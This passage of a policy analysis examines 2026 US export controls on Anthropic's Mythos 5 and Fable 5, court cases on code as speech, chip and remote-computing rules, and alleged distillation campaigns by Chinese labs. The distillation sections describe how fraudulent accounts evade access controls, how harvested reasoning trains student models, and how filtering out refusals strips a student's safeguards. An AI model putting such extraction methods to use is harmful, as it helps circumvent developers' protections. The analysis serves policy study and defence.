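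Commerce could also distinguish the earlier opinions on their facts. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 could not see what its customers were running and supplied no expertise, but Anthropic supplies the model and uses classifiers to monitor what customers ask. BIS warned that any change in the facts might lead to different obligations.

BIS had restricted remote use before. Under one licence exception, it barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, in person or over a network. But the restriction was a condition on computers that had already left the United States. In 2009, BIS also decided not to apply it to cloud services when nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

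These arguments make a good case for giving the government power over remote access, but they are less convincing as evidence that it already had that power in June 2026. For 17 years BIS had told companies, through its opinions, that remote use of computing was not an export, and Mondaq reports that the opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of that month. The outputs theory would support a licence requirement for particular kinds of answer. Commerce instead restricted every conversation with two models, whatever the topic, and did not identify any listed item that the answers could help someone build.

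### The two authorities cited in June

The first authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which deals with emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the first part of section 4817, officials from several agencies identify these technologies, and the public can comment. The Commerce Secretary then establishes controls on those technologies. Congress expressly allowed interim controls at this second stage, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

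Commerce can therefore cite statutory language that describes almost exactly what Lutnick did, but the first stage poses a difficulty. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). It asked whether his department had followed the required interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and on what basis he could skip that process.

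Kessler testified in July that such letters need no interagency review, S&P Global reported. Even if he is right, that does not explain how Fable 5 became an identified technology under section 4817. Commerce could argue that officials had already identified AI as a broad category, or that it can impose an urgent interim control before completing the full process. Neither argument is obviously wrong, but the second would make the consultation requirement easy to avoid.

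The second authority was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in one of a limited group of countries. Such users include an army's intelligence service, and the countries include China, Russia and Venezuela. The power covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not have to put Fable 5 on the control list first.

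Lutnick told Anthropic he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable, given what Mythos 5 could do. But a payment company in Toronto is neither a military-intelligence user nor in a country of concern.

The government's best answer is that remote access is easy to divert. Someone in Toronto can give a password to someone in Moscow in a few seconds, and a buyer in Moscow can disguise his location, so checking where a customer lives does not remove the risk. A machine tool is much harder to divert because somebody has to physically move it.

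However, Americans can share passwords just as easily, and the order left them free to use the models. Identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts would address diversion through online accounts more directly than a rule based on nationality. The argument would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any powerful online service, which would make the list of countries in section 744.22 meaningless. Just Security notes that Commerce usually sends such letters about dealings with specific parties. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, call the use of these grounds against every foreign person unprecedented.

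Commerce ended the dispute without conceding that remote access had never been an export, so the question remained unsettled. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that certain trusted partners could "access" Mythos 5, Reddie reports. Four days later he withdrew the controls, writing that a licence was no longer required for the export or deemed export of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

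### Code and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to require a licence to speak. In the 1990s, courts considered how it applied to export controls on strong encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanation. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a rule requiring official permission before speech) because officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadline and were largely free from court review.

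The *Bernstein* panel stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. Because code also makes computers perform tasks, the court allowed the government to regulate that function if the regulation serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not strike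 down the encryption rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the revised rules.

These cases give AI developers limited help. Weights are even further from human expression than object code, because nobody writes or reads them to communicate an idea. A model's answers are much more like ordinary speech, but courts have not settled whose speech they are, if anyone's. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

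The reasoning in *Bernstein* is more relevant to how Commerce acted. Lutnick's letter contained no standard for granting a licence and no end date, and Anthropic had to stop serving Americans as well. An American customer who lost access could argue that the government had no clear rules for blocking her from receiving lawful information. The government would reply, following *Junger*, that it was controlling a hacking tool and not targeting anyone's opinions. That reply is persuasive for exploit code, but less so for a general-purpose model's other answers.

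### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers, took the question to court on 23 June 2026, when it sued the government in Washington. Some of its developers were Canadians who used Fable 5 from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a small company could not recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable.

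Legion asked the court to set aside the order and said it would seek a preliminary order against its enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order went beyond both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind US financial sanctions. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from IEEPA restrictions.

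The case would have been difficult to win quickly. Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so Legion would have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would also have had to contest a letter addressed to another company.

The court never reached these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the restrictions. Future cases may also end before a ruling, because a company that depends on a model cannot wait a year for one, and the government can end a lawsuit by withdrawing its letter.

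### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress began addressing remote access before the June order. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

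The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate remote access in addition to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary decides that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers negligent as well as deliberate access, though the bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability.

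The programmer in Toronto would fit this definition if Commerce treated the model as the item and found a serious risk. A Canadian student in Boston would fit it too, because he is a foreign person, the server is in Oregon, and the definition does not require him to be abroad.

| Person and action | BIS's advice before June 2026 | June 2026 order | House bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto sends a prompt | No export of the model | Licence required | BIS could require a licence |
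| Canadian student in Boston sends a prompt | No release of the model | Licence required | BIS could require a licence |
| American visiting Toronto sends a prompt | No export of the model | Licence required if use counts as sending the model abroad | Outside the definition of remote access |
| Indian engineer in California opens the weights | Probably a deemed export; licence only if a rule requires it | Licence required | Probably a deemed export, as before |

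Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The evidence is useful but not conclusive, because members of Congress sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they believe an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber cannot change what Congress meant in 2018.

Even if enacted, the bill would not fix every weakness in the June order. Section 4817 would still refer only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so Commerce would have to rely on the new general power over remote access. Commerce would also have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely economic effect, but it would not need the committees' approval.

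### More regular routes for BIS

BIS could give developers a public rule without waiting for Congress, for example by using the temporary 0Y521 series. BIS can add an item to the series with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and the listing normally lasts a year, though BIS can extend it. In January 2020, BIS used the series for software that helps train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

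If BIS similarly listed models with specified cyber capabilities, every developer would know which models it was worried about. But remote use would still not be an export, because the model's weights would stay on the server. To make remote use an export, BIS would also have to revise its definition of release and withdraw or replace the three opinions. A court might still reject the new definition, because Congress defined an export in ECRA as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. In November 2026, BIS avoided part of this difficulty for rented computing power by controlling the chips.

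The Treasury may be able to restrict remote use through sanctions under IEEPA, without having to show that anything was exported. It already restricts some cloud services to Russia this way. But Harvard Law Review doubts that sanctions law would have supported the June order, partly because of the protection for informational materials that Legion invoked.

BIS already has a more suitable tool for the threat Lutnick described. It restricts what Americans may do for foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, and these restrictions cover services as well as goods. In its 2009 opinion, BIS told cloud providers that an earlier version of the restrictions applied to them if they knew their service would directly assist a missile programme in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere.

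Under this approach, Anthropic would have to refuse a customer it knew to be working for Russian military intelligence, and BIS could warn it about other such customers. The programmer in Toronto could keep using Fable 5. The weakness is that a competent intelligence service will not open an account in its own name, so a provider may not know who its customer is.

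## Distillation: copying a capability from a model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can give a company some of a model's abilities without its weights. Engineers call the model that provides the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is over companies that distil somebody else's model without permission, often while operating in a country where the owner does not sell access.

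Distillation's importance for export controls depends on how much of the teacher model's ability the student model acquires. If it acquires most of it, selling access to a foreign customer is a slow way of transferring the teacher's capabilities, however courts define "release".

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It first chooses prompts that cover the skill, such as several thousand bug reports of varying difficulty. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, including the teacher's reasoning if the service shows it. It can then run each repaired program and discard the repairs that fail, because the student would learn their mistakes. It also discards duplicates and refusals. Finally, it adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining answers more probable, and tests the student on bugs that were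 not in the training set.

A developer can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The teacher can supply the problems and the scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude to grade answers against a rubric.

### Matching probabilities and imitating text

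A language model assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Call the teacher's probability for a word *p*(*w*) and the student's *q*(*w*). A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise, at each position in the text,

Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next word. It is zero only when the student gives each word the same probability as the teacher.

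A developer that sees only the finished text has to minimise −ln *q*(*w*) instead, where *w* is the word the teacher wrote. To illustrate what the developer loses, suppose only three words could follow "the bug is in the". For each word, training raises or lowers the student's score by the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push with full probabilities | Push if the teacher writes "loop" |
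|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 60% | 50% | +10 | +50 |
| parser | 30% | 25% | +5 | −25 |
| header | 10% | 25% | −15 | −25 |

One example with full probabilities corrects all three words, whereas the same example with sampled text pushes "parser" down, even though the teacher rates it higher than the student does. These errors cancel out over many samples. The average of −ln *q*(*w*) over the teacher's choices is −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*), which differs from the first formula only by −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*), and training the student cannot change that term. Both methods therefore lead toward the same student, but imitating text takes many more examples.

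A closed service usually allows only the second method because it sends customers text rather than probabilities. Some services have also returned probabilities for the few most likely words, but a model may choose among more than 100,000 at each step. Matching probabilities is also simplest when both models divide text into the same pieces, and rival developers usually divide it differently.

### What a student gains, and what it needs first

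DeepSeek published some of the best evidence on distillation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using its own model as the teacher. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, and trained several smaller open models on them. It tested the smaller models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
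| Distilled student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Distilled student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled student | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Distilled student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of a teacher 20 times its size, and scored far higher than a model that had to work out its own methods from the same starting point. The smallest student learned much less from the same examples. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

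A much smaller experiment gave a similar result. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent. On the same contest, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 (26.7%) to 15 (50%), though with so few questions the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On a set of hard science questions, which also require knowledge, the score rose only from 49% to 56.6%.

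A thousand examples can teach a model that already knows mathematics to work through a problem slowly and check itself, but they cannot teach it much mathematics. Such procedures, including writing code and using tools, seem to transfer well, while broad knowledge transfers badly unless the examples contain it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reached that conclusion about knowledge after finding that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but closed little of the gap on tasks the examples did not cover. Later work on reasoning makes the paper look too pessimistic about procedures, but not about facts.

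Anthropic argues that a student model trained without permission is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a developer that filters out the teacher's refusals removes the examples that would teach the student to refuse.

Most of the computing power behind a distilled model goes into training the student's base model. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba had trained the base models on up to 18 trillion, about 4,500 times as many. Distillation saves a developer the expense of discovering a skill, but someone still has to pay to train the model that learns it. For a small student, the developer can use a base model whose weights another company has published, but a laboratory that wants a student near the frontier has to do most of the training itself.

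### The allegations and their numbers

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported the same month that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its reasoning, but did not publicly attribute the campaign to a Chinese laboratory.

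Anthropic gave the most detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and Alibaba later. Johnson (2026) reports the Alibaba figures in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

| Accused company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Included in the total below | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
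| MiniMax | Included in the total below | Over 13 million |
| These three together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | 28.8 million in six weeks |

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 27 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many programmers send. Anthropic says that patterns across accounts reveal such campaigns, for example tens of thousands of similar prompts testing the same narrow skill. It says it was monitoring MiniMax's campaign when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

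On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest government account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their distillation campaigns. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

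The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before Johnson published his article, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it had used contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

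### What outsiders could check

Outsiders have been unable to verify most of these claims. Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns with "high confidence" based on internet addresses, account metadata and information from other companies, and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It has not published the underlying records, which would expose customer data and its detection methods. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about K3.

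The joint advisory makes the distillation claims more credible, because three agencies with their own sources reached the same view. But it also contains an error. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and about seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have given the wrong dates. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone build on.

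The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the answers might not have added much, though. If the 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $4,500. The same assumptions give about $390,000 for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Distilling saves a laboratory the research behind the answers, which can be worth far more than their price.

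The totals may also include activity that is not distillation. Anthropic says that the resellers mix extraction with unrelated customers' requests, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also found queries to Moonshot's Kimi models that had gone to Claude instead, including one linked to the Chinese military about the analysis of surveillance video. People who get answers this way are using Claude's abilities, but distillation occurs only if someone keeps the answers and trains another model on them.

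The dates also limit how much K3 could have gained from Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then for three weeks before Kratsios's post, and Moonshot had already announced K3 by then. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters normally takes months, so Fable 5's answers are unlikely to have shaped more than the last stages of K3's training. The accusation could still be true, because those stages matter a great deal for reasoning and coding.

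### What developers have done

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing ones. A developer can close an account for breaking this rule, but a lawsuit against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name would be slow and hard to win. Developers have therefore relied mainly on technical measures.

Anthropic first tightened identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often, and shared information with other laboratories and cloud companies. In October 2026 it focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. Reasoning is the most valuable training data because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic now limits how stored reasoning can move between accounts and models, and uses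 classifiers to block attempts to extract it. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements of reasoning extracted on its platform. Nobody has audited it, and it cannot show whether the same companies have turned to another provider.

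Even a 99% cut in the number of exchanges may leave enough to be useful. A campaign as large as Alibaba's alleged one would still collect 288,000, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 to change how a model reasons. But they chose those 1,000 carefully, and a laboratory that wants broad improvement at the frontier needs far more.

The measures also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, a company that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked each day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. Anthropic says it has also given up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

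According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the three government agencies also suggest that providers send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. This would make stolen data less valuable, but a wrongly suspected hospital or university would get worse answers without knowing it. Providers would do better to use silent measures only for confirmed cases and give other suspected users a visible refusal that they can contest.

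### Government action up to December 2026

By the autumn, the executive branch had made accusations and issued advice about distillation, but it had not punished anyone for it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, and the agencies say it was still distilling American models in mid-2026. Being listed does little to stop a company that sends its prompts under another name.

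Congress is considering several bills. The most developed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced in April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying to build or improve another model, where the user evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, an interagency committee would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their American assets.

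As introduced, the bill requires the Entity List vote to cover only attacks that occur after officials finish their first assessment, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not trigger it, although the President could still impose sanctions for them. Because the definition includes breaches of a developer's terms, a company could influence who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its contract. The definition also has no minimum volume and applies to foreigners anywhere, so it could cover a university group in Warsaw that trained a small model on a few thousand answers. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes that would stop large-scale copying without discouraging legitimate research. Adding a minimum volume would be a simple change of this kind.

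The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) still called for the bill to be enacted in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. It would also create a public list, but Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury departments would then be responsible for imposing export controls and sanctions on the companies named.

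Other proposals are milder. A July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would help American developers work together against theft and distillation, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a House bill of 22 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them.

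The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report in November that recommended penalising illicit extraction. But in early December, congressional leaders settled which technology measures to attach to the annual defence bill, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* names three, all dealing with chips or chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, who gave the final approval, is a sponsor of the Senate distillation bill.

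### Is access the same as transfer?

The evidence that distillation can copy a capability comes from results like DeepSeek's, in which a student model trained on its teacher's answers got most of the way to the teacher's score. Distillation may also transfer the abilities that worry governments most. The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models to build GLM-5.3, which a US government testing body rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the claim is right, a licence requirement on the American models' weights would not have covered the transfer.

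Export controls are concerned with how much capability crosses the border, which does not depend on how common distillation is or how American developers trained their own models. A common reply to complaints about distillation is that everybody does it, and Kratsios and the three agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in itself. Johnson notes the complaint that American developers trained their models on other people's work, mostly without consent or payment. These are fair points about who is entitled to complain.

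A more important reply is that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress. Chinese laboratories still have to build capable base models, and they have other sources of help. The November report found that American firms also supply data for training Chinese models, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on advanced Nvidia servers as well as on Claude's answers. Anthropic itself attributes only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, the best-known of the accused laboratories. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. A small amount of well-chosen data can matter more than its size suggests, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, but Claude's answers seem unlikely to have been central to V3.

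Measuring accurately how much distillation contributed would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do. Anthropic's new defences offer a rougher test. If they work as well as Anthropic says, and other American developers match them, laboratories that depend on distillation should fall further behind during 2027.

On present evidence, users can copy a model's capabilities from its answers only by collecting them in bulk, and even then only in part. The programmer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 about her payment software gets nothing that anyone could use to build a rival model, but a laboratory equipped to use millions of targeted exchanges can copy much of a model's skill from them. This supports controls on large-scale collection, such as a better-drafted version of the House bill, much more than it supports requiring a licence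 for every foreign user. Anthropic already blocked access from China when these campaigns took place, so under a rule based on nationality it would still have had to detect the false accounts in the same way.

Supporters of chip controls draw different lessons from distillation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls it a loophole that lets China get around the controls. Anthropic argues that it makes the controls more necessary, because extraction at scale also takes advanced chips. But fine-tuning a small student takes very little chip time, only seven chip-hours in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a model the size of K3, which needs large numbers of chips for its original training and to serve customers.

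## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Distilling a rival's model, running stolen weights and training a model from scratch all require chips, so chip controls affect all three ways of getting a capable model. The United States has used these controls against China since October 2022, more than two years before it first added model weights to its export control list.

### Why governments count chips

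An inspector can count chips, so officials can limit them without first measuring a model's hacking ability. Developers and agencies disagree about how to measure that ability. Chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. The rate is doubled because each step includes a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16,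 or 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers because it performs twice as many operations a second, each with half as many bits.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability. A shortage of chips limits how large a model a country can train, how many copies it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. But officials can't use chip limits to block one dangerous ability and leave the rest, because the same chips can run a cyberattack or a shopping assistant.

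TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. The chip has to read a model's weights again for each new word the model generates, so bandwidth often determines how fast the model runs. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about 40% more bandwidth. The H200 is clearly better for running models, but a rule based on TPP treats the two chips as equal.

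### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. Its TPP was low enough to avoid the existing controls, but its memory bandwidth was high. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By July the government had changed its position and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

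In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to export such chips from the United States to users in China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). This time BIS set limits on both measures, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

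The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it ships to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also rule out military and weapons users and list the customers in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will use the chips remotely.

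One licence condition covers models as well as chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give military, weapons or blacklisted users remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. BIS can therefore use the hardware licence to restrict the weights of a Chinese model trained in China. It can do this without ECCN 4E091, which it removed in November.

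As worded, the condition would prevent a developer that rents licensed H200s in Shanghai from publishing its weights, since anyone could then download them. This would be hard to enforce because BIS would have to show which chips trained a model, and a developer that also owns other chips could say it used those.

The January rule treats Chinese companies more harshly outside China than inside it. BIS still presumes it will refuse H200s for a Shanghai company's data centre in Malaysia, but it will consider the same company's application to use them in Shanghai. The company's obvious alternative was to rent someone else's chips in Malaysia.

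### A data centre in Johor

Chinese companies rented computing power on a large scale. National Law Review notes that as BIS tightened its chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top importers of AI chips. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this through a new section of the EAR, 744.24.

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s. It rents 600 to a games company in Shenzhen and 200 to a Singapore software firm whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The provision applies when a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. An H100's exact TPP is 15,832, so neither customer exceeds the threshold alone. But WilmerHale explains that BIS counts the access all such companies receive, and the 800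 H100s together provide about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold.

A supplier that knows about these customers now needs a licence to sell the data centre more advanced chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. The Malaysian company can't avoid this requirement by moving half the work to a second site in Indonesia if the two sites operate as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole; a digital connection is enough to link them.

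Under the EAR, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. To show that it did not know, the supplier has to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn buyers that they need BIS's permission to switch to the restricted use later.

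The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest items. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models. A Chinese retailer could therefore rank its goods on rented chips in Johor, but it would lose the exemption if a language model on the same system also wrote the product descriptions.

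Data centres that were already serving D:5 companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", Morrison Foerster reports.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, so the new limit is less than half as high.

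For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, and 40% of the peak rate is a reasonable assumption. That leaves 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlled weights, would take

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s.

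Smaller training runs are easily feasible. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier.

| Training job | Operations | Time at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, 32-billion-parameter student | 7.7 × 10^20 | 43 minutes |
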